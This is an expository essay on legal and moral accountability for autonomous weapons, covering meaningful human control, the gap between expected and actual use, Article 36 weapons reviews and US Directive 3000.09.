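# Accountability for autonomous weapons and the match between expected and actual use

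## Autonomous weapons, human control and accountability

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it decides roughly what kind of thing it may strike, where, and for how long, but the weapon selects the specific target and the moment of attack. If it hits a bus full of civilians, somebody should have to answer for that, but it is not obvious who. Governments, armed forces, lawyers and philosophers have argued over this question since the early 2010s. It is easiest to answer when both the soldiers' use of the weapon and the weapon's behavior matched what the people who approved it had expected.

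States that discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a description of them in September 2026. It covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts had required "functionally integrated" components. Aurel Sari, a scholar of international law, argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the looser wording lets the boundary of the weapon shift. In a networked force, one sensor may find a candidate target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and the parts may swap roles as circumstances change. Nobody can then list all the weapon's parts in advance, which makes it difficult to approve.

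A weapon system still counts as autonomous if an operator set the parameters of its targets beforehand. Diplomats specified this in an earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS).

### Existing kinds

Weapons that fit the definition existed before the debate began. Missile-defence systems such as the Phalanx gun, which protects warships, fire automatically at incoming missiles because a person would react too slowly. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) counted at least 30 countries with such defensive systems. The crew sets the rules of engagement, decides when to activate the system and watches it so that they can turn it off if the situation changes, but does not fire each shot. These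 systems have been in service for decades and have caused little legal controversy.

A loitering munition flies over an area until it finds something to attack, then dives on it and explodes. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives the example of the Harpy, a mobile weapon already in service in 2014 that attacks without a human approving the specific target. The Harpy homes in on radar emissions, so its users know the type of target but may not know which radar it will find.

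Drones with autonomous terminal guidance are a borderline case. A pilot flies the drone by radio until a target appears on the screen, marks it, and lets software steer the last stretch, so that jamming near the target matters less. The drone falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon if the software only follows the object the pilot marked, because a human selected the target, but inside it if the software may search for another vehicle after losing the first. An observer on the ground could not tell which kind of drone it was, and a software update might be enough to turn the first kind into the second. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in combat in a few cases, though not on a wide scale.

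### The people in a weapon's life

Developers write the software and set the limits within which it can act. Testers run the weapon in simulations and on ranges to learn how it behaves. Reviewers, often military lawyers, carry out the weapons review, a legal check of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of states. The deployer, usually a commander, decides to use the weapon in a given operation. An operator activates it and, where the design allows, supervises it. The state acquires the weapon, sends its forces into battle and has duties under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. One person may fill two of these roles, and a large programme will have hundreds of people in some roles.

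This division of labour predates autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the researcher Merel Ekelhof describes a routine air strike, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than 50 targeting practitioners. An F-16 pilot flies through cloud and heavy rain at night to hit a military compound with satellite-guided bombs. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already vetted the target, and planners have estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies within range and releases the bombs when the computer suggests it, probably without ever seeing the compound and without doing any legal analysis. Ekelhof concludes that control over force is spread across an organisation, and that it may be wrong to ask whether the operator alone has control.

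When more people share control of an autonomous weapon, more people might have to answer for a bad strike. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lena Trabucco discusses the "many hands problem", in which so many people contribute to an autonomous weapon that it becomes hard to say who is responsible when it malfunctions. She wants attention to shift from the operator back to the developers and to the campaign planners who decide whether such a weapon belongs in a given environment.

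### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews. The group had noticed that a minister promised Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control, while the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as lawful if the system assessed the legal principles properly. The group added the word "meaningful" because it argued that a person will always set some parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out very little.

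Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over every individual attack, and gave three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a target was suggested, the mission's objectives and the weapon's effects. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome. An attack may include several target objects, but control is no longer meaningful once a weapon makes a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and context.

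The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread before people agreed on what it meant. By 2014, as UNIDIR observed, people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks", so that some meant control over the weapon, some over its critical functions and some over each attack. The United States preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

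The fullest early attempt to define "meaningful human control" was *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for delegates to the April 2016 CCW meeting. It starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control. It then lists four elements of meaningful human control.

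- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The weapon should function predictably within known parameters and degrade gracefully when something breaks. Operators should be able to find out which goals and reasoning lay behind its actions.
- **Accurate information for the user.** This means information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context in which it will work.
- **Timely human action and a potential for timely intervention.** A person must start the process while the information behind the decision still holds. "Timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system may do the intervening where a human would be too slow.
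- **Accountability to a certain standard.** After the event, some process must locate responsibility or liability with human agents.

The two authors argue that liability must be "apportioned equitably" and that sanctions must fit both the wrongdoing and the severity of the harm. In their view, the person whose actions most directly tie the system together may carry the primary burden, but the organisations that produced the system must also face accountability. The paper gives no formula for dividing liability. It also does not specify how much predictability or information is sufficient, which the authors regard as a political choice.

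In their account, a weapon's predictability depends on the context of its use as well as on the machine. A commander becomes less able to foresee what a weapon will do as the environment grows more complex, the area wider and the time longer. Developers who want a predictable weapon must therefore also supply guidance and constraints on the contexts in which it may be used.

Trabucco doubts that accountability belongs in a definition of control. She argues that responsibility matters after an attack, whereas control must affect how the system behaves. She directs this objection at Article 36's 2013 list, but it applies equally to the 2016 list. Roff and Moyes offer something of a reply, which is that accountability also works in advance, because people who know they will face consequences take more care over what they design, approve and launch. This depends on people believing that somebody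 will trace a bad outcome back to them, which is a lot to assume when many people are involved in a weapon's design and use.

Horowitz and Scharre approached human control by asking how soldiers, pilots and naval crews control the weapons they already have. They objected to standards that no army has ever met. One campaign group had proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting the attack. They replied that this would outlaw weapons as old as the catapult and the thrown rock. Their own standard has three components: human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully; and designers, testers and the people who train operators make effective control over the weapon possible.

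Horowitz and Scharre largely agree with Roff and Moyes but disagree with them about intervention. They consider a general requirement to abort or retarget a weapon after launch infeasible and unprecedented, so in their account more depends on what people knew and did before launch. They also treat accountability as a result of the components of human control rather than one of them. A person who decides consciously and with adequate information remains answerable for the decision, and if one person chooses the target and another releases the weapon, each is answerable for their own part.

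Their paper also describes two schools of thought on the purpose of meaningful human control. One regards it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they can comply with existing law, which is the same whether a soldier or an autonomous weapon carries out the attack. The other regards it as an additional legal requirement, comparable to the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. On that view, a weapon that could satisfy every existing rule would still be unlawful if humans lacked meaningful control over it. Horowitz and Scharre did not take a side, but they pressed the second school to say what problem existing law leaves unsolved. The possible problems they identified were accountability, moral responsibility and the danger that a malfunctioning weapon might engage many wrong targets before anyone stopped it.

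The split has continued. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, Turkey stated for the record its understanding that the references to control and human judgement in the CCW text set no new legal standard. By contrast, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for rules that go beyond existing law.

### Responsibility and accountability

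Writers on autonomous weapons often use "responsibility" and "accountability" interchangeably, but the distinction is useful. A person or body is responsible for an outcome if it can fairly be attributed to them, morally or legally. They are accountable if they have to explain the outcome to someone with the power to judge it and impose consequences. A developer who ignored a known fault may be responsible for a death but never have to account for it, because nobody investigated. A commander may have to account for a strike to an inquiry, which then finds that the fault lay elsewhere.

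Responsibility itself comes in several forms:

- Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. It depends on what a person knew, could have foreseen and could have prevented, and it needs no court.
- Criminal responsibility belongs to individuals, and a court decides it. The prosecution must normally prove a mental element, the intent, knowledge or recklessness that the crime requires.
- State responsibility falls on a country when conduct attributable to it, such as that of its armed forces, breaches an international obligation. The state must then stop the breach and repair the harm. Nobody has to convict a soldier first.

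An accountability gap arises when a weapon does wrongful harm and no person can fairly be held to account. Horowitz and Scharre describe how a weapon that complies with the law when it works properly might malfunction and strike the wrong target, one that no human chose. They give a real example from the Iraq War in 2003, when the American Patriot air defence system mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. The main dispute is whether such cases leave nobody to hold to account or only make the responsible person harder to identify.

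### Expected use, actual use and mismatch

Expected use means the targets, places, times, conditions and behaviour for which people designed, reviewed, tested and approved a weapon. The diplomats of the GGE on LAWS used the phrase in their December 2025 draft. Actual use means how and where soldiers used the weapon, what they used it against, and what it did. A mismatch is any difference between the two.

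The user may cause a mismatch between expected and actual use by sending a weapon meant for tanks in open country into a town. UNIDIR doubted that limits on where a weapon may be used would hold in practice, because armed forces have always put weapons to new uses when they needed to. The surroundings may also cause a mismatch, since a system that behaves predictably at sea may not do so in a city full of unfamiliar objects. Or the machine may do something that its makers never saw in testing. UNIDIR's paper adds that a weapon's action may be predictable even when its result in a particular place is a surprise. It also matters whose expectation is meant, because behaviour that a programmer finds predictable may surprise a commander.

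Trabucco opens her article with an invented case that shows how hard it can be to say whether a weapon's actual use departed from its expected use. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote location, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and asks its operators for permission to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires without having received an answer, and six noncombatants die. A planner had authorised strikes in remote areas. On the map, the vehicle was perhaps still in one, but the planner presumably took "remote" to mean that no bystanders would be near. The developers may have built the drone to treat silence as consent and told the reviewers so. If so, the drone did what the developers and reviewers expected, and the fault lies in what they were willing to approve. But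 if they never told the planner or the operator, the same shot was expected by one group and not by the other.

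## Why accountability depends on use matching expectation

Blaming someone for a death caused by an autonomous weapon normally requires showing both a mental element, such as intent or knowledge, and a causal link between the person's actions and the death. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, treats these as general requirements of moral and legal accountability, although their exact scope varies.

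An autonomous weapon puts both the mental element and the causal link in doubt, because no human picks the specific target. Knowledge of the weapon's expected behaviour can supply the mental element. A commander who knows that a munition attacks anything with the heat signature of a tank, and that it will search a certain valley for an hour, knows roughly what she is about to cause, even if she cannot say which vehicle it will hit. Her decision to launch it within those limits supplies the causal link. A mismatch between expected and actual use weakens one or both. If the munition attacks something she had no reason to expect, she lacked the relevant knowledge. If somebody else redirects it to another valley, her decision also contributes less to the outcome.

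No single source states this requirement in full, so it has to be pieced together from several. The wording about expectation comes from the ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), which lists a weapon's predictability and reliability "in its intended or expected circumstances of use" among the possible elements of human control. The same paper says that an operator can be held accountable for a weapon that is predictable enough, but that if the weapon is unpredictable, the programmers and commanders may lack the knowledge or intent that the law requires. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) describes predictability and reliability as ways of connecting human intent to the consequences of an attack.

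According to Roff and Moyes, people use predictability and reliability to measure whether a machine still functions as intended. The United Kingdom told the CCW's experts in 2020 that commanders can be accountable for a weapon only if they sufficiently understand both the weapon and the environment. Kwik distinguishes a mental part from a causal part and lists what supplies each.

### Kwik's framework

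Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, collected what states, campaign groups, international organisations and academics had written about meaningful human control between 2013 and 2021. Their lists of criteria were hard to combine because they presented each criterion as a separate demand. Eklund, in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), had already sorted such definitions into six key elements and noticed that some affected others. Kwik rearranged the six into five nodes and drew an arrow wherever his sources described one element as providing, requiring or affecting another. The arrows put the nodes in chronological order, following the way armed forces plan a strike, and the diagram represents the reasoning of one person, the deployer.

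The first requirement is awareness, which means the deployer must understand the weapon, the place where it will operate, and how the weapon will respond to conditions there, including an enemy who tries to jam or deceive it. Kwik repeats a well-known and possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that seemed to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones with high accuracy but was actually distinguishing cloudy skies from sunny ones. A deployer who knew only the accuracy figure would have had the wrong expectations.

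The second node is weaponeering, the military term for choosing the means to produce a desired effect on a target. It includes the option of not using the autonomous weapon, which Kwik regards as the most powerful control a deployer has. If the deployer does use the weapon, context control covers the limits on the mission, such as the types of target, the area and the duration. It may also include a live link that lets an operator supervise the weapon and intervene, though Kwik notes that some of his sources consider the link indispensable and others deny that the law requires it.

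Predictability is the fourth node. Nobody can produce it directly, because it results from awareness and context control together. A deployer who only partly understands a weapon can therefore recover some predictability by limiting the context of its use more tightly.

In Kwik's framework, awareness and predictability supply the mental element of accountability, because a deployer who understood the weapon and could foresee its effects cannot plead ignorance afterwards. Weaponeering and context control supply causation. A deployer who chose a weapon badly suited to the surroundings, or left out limits that a reasonable officer would have set, caused the violation even though the machine selected the target. Kwik is replying to the argument that nobody ever has both elements at once, since the programmer may have the knowledge but is remote from the attack, while the commander is close to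 the attack but may not have foreseen the malfunction.

The reply works well against a careless deployer. It is weaker where a careful deployer was surprised, because the mental element rests on a prediction that turned out to be wrong. One of Kwik's peer reviewers thought that he might underestimate the "black box" character of AI. Kwik's partial answer is that a deployer who cannot understand an opaque weapon cannot lawfully use it, so using it anyway is itself a fault. This helps only when the deployer recognises that the weapon is opaque, and not when a weapon that everyone believes they understand has a hidden defect.

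### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, borrowed the idea of "guidance control" from the philosophy of free will, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used it to explain when people are responsible for everyday actions. A person has guidance control over an action if the process that leads to it can recognise and respond to reasons and is the person's own. Someone in the grip of a phobia may fail the first test, and someone acting after brainwashing fails the second. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the two tests to actions that people carry out through machines, and called the resulting conditions tracking and tracing. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) calls this the standard account of meaningful human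 control.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds both to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) labels these "world-tracking" and "reason-tracking". The first comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose that a commander relies on a system to detect children near a target. The system tracks the presence of children if two conditionals hold:

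- If children were present, the system would indicate that they were.
- If no children were present, the system would not indicate that they were.

A single correct output does not establish this, because the conditionals also cover situations that have not arisen. The two philosophers give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on the available pictures but would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

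Reason-tracking means that the system's behaviour would change if the commander's relevant reasons changed. For example, she might want to stop attacking a group of vehicles if she learned that they had begun to carry refugees.

A system can meet the tracking condition without coping with every setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that an automated car unable to deal safely with cyclists may remain under meaningful human control if it has a lane separate from them. Similarly, a munition that cannot recognise civilian vehicles may be controllable in an empty desert. Its tracking may fail once somebody uses it elsewhere, so an approval has to describe the place of use as well as the weapon.

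Under the tracing condition, at least one human involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. That person may have acted long before the harm, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of an earlier decision to drink.

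Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this condition can fail without any misuse. The programmers know the weapon's limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training, so it may surprise them even when it does exactly what the programmers expected. Tracing requires someone who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, and nobody in this case does both.

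Identifying a responsible person requires tracing as well as tracking, since the definition of tracking leaves open whether the relevant reasons are those of the commander, the designer or the legislator. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that some moral reasons, such as the reason to avoid needless suffering, may apply to everyone, so the fact that a system responds to them does not show who in particular is responsible.

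### The human as accountability attractor

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini derive a stricter standard from international criminal law. They argue that human control over weapons has three purposes: to stop malfunctioning weapons from harming civilians, to keep decisions over life and death with moral agents, and to make a human the "accountability attractor". By this last phrase they mean that someone must have enough control over the attack that a court could justly convict them if the weapon did what would otherwise be a war crime.

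They worry that everyone involved will have a plausible defence. The commander could not have predicted a bizarre error of perception. The engineers and reviewers had limited roles and could not test the weapon against every possible battlefield. They think compensation from the state would not solve this, because repairing harm and punishing a crime serve different purposes.

Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore trust limits that a commander sets beforehand less than Kwik does. They think such limits suffice only if they are so tight in space and time that targeting decisions remain reliably traceable to a human. Otherwise, in their view, a human should choose the target by default, with exceptions for particular weapons and uses that states have agreed on. Accountability would then depend less on anyone's ability to predict what the weapon will select. This default would also remove much of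 the reason for having an autonomous weapon, and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds it paradoxical to pursue autonomy and then restrict it to satisfy a requirement of control.

### Condition or result?

Roff and Moyes count accountability among the elements of meaningful human control, whereas Kwik calls it a "goal-element" that follows naturally once the deployer has done everything else properly. An army whose commanders understand their weapons and confine them well, but which never investigates a bad strike, lacks meaningful human control if accountability is a condition of that control. If accountability is instead a result, the army has control but fails to use the accountability that control makes possible.

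Some of what Roff and Moyes write supports Kwik's view, because it makes accountability depend on control. They expect accountability to become "more straightforward" once states accept a requirement of control, because the people exerting control will already be identifiable as responsible. They also point out that, under the existing doctrine of command responsibility, a commander answers for failing to prevent or punish crimes by her subordinates only if she had effective control over them.

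But their point that accountability also works in advance favours the other side, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account supports that point. In this account, a commander who does not feel answerable for a weapon's actions may fail the tracing condition, whatever her formal duties, so expecting to answer for an attack is part of controlling it.

Separating the expectation of having to answer for an attack from the answering itself removes much of the disagreement. The expectation can be a condition of control because it exists before the attack and influences how people behave. Answering is a result of control, since it happens afterwards and draws on the knowledge and causal links that control created. Even then, it is too optimistic to say that accountability "follows naturally" from control. A deployer's awareness and choice of limits make it fair to hold her to account, but somebody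 still has to establish what happened and have the power to impose consequences. Kwik does include an assessment after the strike, though mainly as a source of lessons for the next one.

### One munition in four cases

Suppose a state has approved a loitering munition for use against armoured vehicles in open desert. The munition circles over a marked area for up to an hour and dives on anything that fits its profile of an armoured vehicle. In desert trials it ignored cars and trucks. The approval forbids its use over towns, because in trials there it misidentified buses as armoured vehicles.

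**Used and behaving as expected.** A commander launches the munition over the desert and it destroys an armoured vehicle. If the attack was lawful, there is no wrong to answer for. But suppose she had reports that crews in the area were surrendering, and the munition killed one of those crews. She knew it would attack any armoured vehicle, surrendering or not, and she chose to launch it, so both the mental element and the causal link are present. Not knowing which vehicle it would strike does not excuse her. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), users must assess in advance the lawfulness of all possible strikes throughout the area and period of use, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. Reviewers may share responsibility if they knew the munition could not recognise surrender and approved it without a restriction to address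 this.

Suppose the commander sends the munition over a town, outside its approved use, and it hits a bus. The munition behaved as the trials had shown it would in a town. If the commander knew its limits, she had both the knowledge and the causal role needed for responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report Mark Roorda's argument that responsibility in such cases clearly traces to the commander's conscious and culpable decision. Similarly, the ICRC describes a commander who is liable for deploying an anti-personnel weapon in a populated area when it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. But the two philosophers caution that commanders may not really understand what they are using. If nobody told this commander that the munition might hit buses, some or all of the responsibility moves to the people who trained her and wrote her instructions.

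A munition may behave unexpectedly even when the commander keeps to every approved limit. For example, the evening sun might warm one side of a herder's water truck in an unusual pattern, causing the munition to dive on the truck even though it had ignored trucks in every trial. The commander's launch is still a cause of the strike, but she had good reason to believe the munition would not attack trucks.

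If someone the commander relied on has failed, responsibility may trace back to that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the comparison with a pilot, who has a duty to check the aircraft's systems but inevitably depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If a tester saw the munition attack a truck at dusk and left it out of the report, the tester knew something the commander did not, and the omission contributed to the death. If the developers should have run trials at dusk and did not bother, they may be at fault for what they failed to learn.

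The hard case is when everyone worked competently and nobody had come across the error. The commander then has a causal role but did not know of the error. The developers did not know of it either, and their causal role is more distant. Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow locate a responsibility gap here. The commander could still be blamed under strict liability, but Kwik agrees with those who consider this unfair to someone who had neither knowledge nor intent.

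The hard version requires a surprise outside both the known error rate and any uncertainty the commander should have recognised. If the trials had shown that the munition attacks roughly one truck in two hundred, and she accepted that risk, the herder's death falls within what she expected, even though she could not have known when it would happen. She must then justify having taken the risk. The ICRC also suggests that a commander who knowingly deploys a weapon whose effects she cannot predict may be criminally responsible for resulting violations if the decision was reckless in the circumstances.

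**Used outside its approval and behaving unexpectedly.** The commander sends the munition over the town, although it was not approved for use in towns. A fault in its navigation software takes it out of the marked area, and it strikes a clinic several kilometres away. The developers can then blame the commander for the unapproved use, and she can blame them for not warning her about the fault.

Responsibility here depends on whether the unapproved use contributed to the fault. If tall buildings blocked the satellite signal and the software handled the loss badly, the commander can hardly use the munition's unpredictability as an excuse, because she took it out of the only conditions in which anybody had grounds to predict its behaviour. The developers may share the blame if they should have made it shut down safely. If the fault would have occurred over the desert anyway, the commander is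 still answerable for breaking the rules, but the deaths at the clinic raise the same difficulty as the death of the herder.

### Lawful plans and knowing departures

These cases show that accountability strictly requires only that someone foresaw, or should have foreseen, the kind of harm that occurred and could have done something about it. Actual use need not match the approval, but keeping the weapon to its expected use is the most dependable way to ensure that there is such a person, because the weapon then stays within conditions that somebody has studied.

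An unlawful plan remains unlawful even when the weapon's actual use matches it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it anyway to gain a military advantage. The weapon does what she wants and she understands what she is doing, so the attack meets both the tracking and the tracing condition. The attack is still unlawful, and she is plainly culpable. The same would be true of a state that approved a munition for attacks on civilian traffic, tested it thoroughly and then used it as planned, and its records would show very clearly who was responsible.

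Knowingly departing from the approved use, however, can make responsibility clearer. When the commander sends the desert munition over a town, the written prohibition is evidence of what she knew. Without it, she could say she thought the munition was a general-purpose weapon. She may have had a good reason, for instance that tanks were shelling the town's hospital and she had no other weapon within reach. That might excuse her, but she is the one who has to explain her decision.

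## Stating the expected use and testing the weapon against it

In states that have joined Additional Protocol I, the written prohibition that counts against the commander in the last example can come from the weapons review. Article 36 obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its employment "in some or all circumstances". Few weapons are unlawful in all circumstances, so reviewers may approve a weapon with conditions on its use. Those conditions are the start of a statement of expected use.

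The article does not specify which circumstances the reviewers must consider. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which draws on the report of the committee that drafted the article, states must analyse the weapon's "normal or expected use". They need not foresee every misuse, because people can use almost any weapon unlawfully, as when a soldier shoots prisoners with a rifle.

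Reviewing a rifle is fairly simple because the soldier distinguishes civilians from combatants when firing, and the reviewers mainly need to know what the bullet does. In an autonomous weapon, software makes part of that distinction, so the reviewers need to know how well it recognises targets and in which conditions. They can learn this only from test results.

Misuse is also harder to separate from expected use. Suppose an army approves the loitering munition for open desert only, but owns no other munition of the kind and expects its next war to be in towns. UNIDIR has observed that armed forces put weapons to new uses when they need to, which suggests that this army will use the munition in towns. Under the commentary, reviewers need not imagine every misuse, but it can hardly be read as excusing them from considering one this obvious.

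Article 36 leaves the procedure to each state and does not require anyone to publish the result. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but Wood and Hamilton (2026) explain in *Winning by the Rules* that it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. They distinguish this legal review from two other American processes: a senior-level policy review for autonomous weapons and the test programme that establishes what a weapon can do. All three draw on the same evidence.

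### What a usable statement contains

A statement of expected use is useful only if testers can test the weapon against it and a commander can tell whether her use of the weapon still falls within it. The following example, for the desert munition, uses invented figures.

| Subject | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Enemy vehicles | Tracked armoured vehicles of six listed models, engines running |
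| Terrain | Remote areas | Open sand or gravel, no inhabited building within 5 km |
| Weather and light | Most conditions | Full daylight, wind below 40 km/h, no blowing dust |
| Civilian presence | Low | No refugee movement or market traffic in the past 24 hours |
| Duration | Short missions | 60 minutes from launch, then the munition dives into an empty area |
| Countermeasures | Resists jamming | Tested against satellite jamming, not against decoys |
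| Known failures | None significant | Mistakes buses for armoured vehicles; untested on trucks at dusk |

In Trabucco's hypothetical drone strike, a required distance from the nearest inhabited building would have given the planner and the developers a shared definition of "remote", which the developers could have programmed the drone to apply.

The entry on known failures contributes most to accountability because the deployer learns from it what the testers saw, such as the munition targeting buses. It should also list what nobody has tested. Otherwise, a commander may assume that decoys are no problem because the entry doesn't mention them.

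The statement of expected use also has to be narrow enough to test. Seven conditions with only five possible values each would give 78,125 combinations. No army will test a munition in all of them, so somebody has to decide which ones matter and forbid or flag the rest.

### Directive 3000.09

The best-known national procedure is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known by its number, Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most of its other provisions concern how the department makes sure that a weapon will do what those people intend.

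Every autonomous weapon must go through developmental and operational testing, however the department buys it. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel of advisers to the Pentagon, says developmental testing aims to ensure that a system can meet its design requirements. Operational testing checks whether the system works for its mission when ordinary troops use it. The Directive requires both kinds of testing to be realistic, which includes an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures, and requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior".

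The tests must also show that the weapon keeps its engagements within time, area and other limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator. A munition that loses its satellite signal over the desert should therefore not keep searching by guesswork.

The 2012 text required testing and training to "ensure" all this, whereas the 2023 text requires them to provide "sufficient confidence". Scharre (2023) calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no finite number of tests can ensure how a weapon will behave. But the Directive gives no figure for "sufficient". It assigns an under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so how strict the whole procedure is depends on numbers set outside the Directive.

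Under the Directive, a weapon fails if it does not perform "as intended or designed", whether the cause is a coding error, a confused operator, enemy jamming or an unanticipated situation on the battlefield. This is close to the definition of a mismatch. The Directive aims for a level of unintended engagements that the department finds acceptable while the mission succeeds, rather than the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking anything.

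**Senior review.** Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three top officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

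At the first review, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that plans for realistic testing exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review. At the second, they check the results of that testing. They also check that training and doctrine enable operators to understand the weapon's limitations, and that somebody will monitor changes in the operational environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. This monitoring is needed because the expected use can go out of date.

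Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review. A gun like the Phalanx is exempt if an operator supervises it and it defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles. So are semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets an operator has selected. The desert munition would not qualify as semi-autonomous, because under the Directive a general class of targets, such as a model of tank, does not count as a group that an operator has selected.

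This exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but that the armed forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The Directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon autonomously without the approval required for autonomous use. If a commander under pressure does so anyway, the weapon will be operating in a way that no senior reviewer considered and that possibly nobody tested seriously.

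The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the waiver a significant loophole. It also notes that a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. Outsiders can hardly tell whether this has changed. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that another spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defence authorisation act for 2026 now requires the Pentagon to report waivers to the congressional defence committees, including the weapon, the rationale and the expected duration.

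### The 2026 order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for rigorous testing and reliable, controllable systems. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text. In late September, Wood and Hamilton still described the senior review as taking place before development and before fielding.

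*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Directive is on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. An annual review could help, since a policy written for one generation of software may not address the faults of the next. US Senator Gallego (2026) worries more about haste. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he asks what would mitigate the risks if the revision shortens testing, speeds up fielding or limits commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

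Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's bill that would extend the Directive to mission planning, because software that generates target lists may affect an attack as much as software in the munition does.

Suppliers also have views about expected use. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon retaliated. Whoever was right about the contract, "any lawful use" is a poor statement of expected use for testing, because a use can be lawful in principle even if no one has checked that the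 model is fit for it.

### The British procedure

The United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I, so its weapons reviews fulfil a treaty obligation. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre in Shrivenham carry them out. Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI in defence, governs how the ministry develops and uses AI. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, dates version 1.1 of the publication to 13 November 2024 and gives the publication's standard as "appropriate human oversight". The ministry's wider policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

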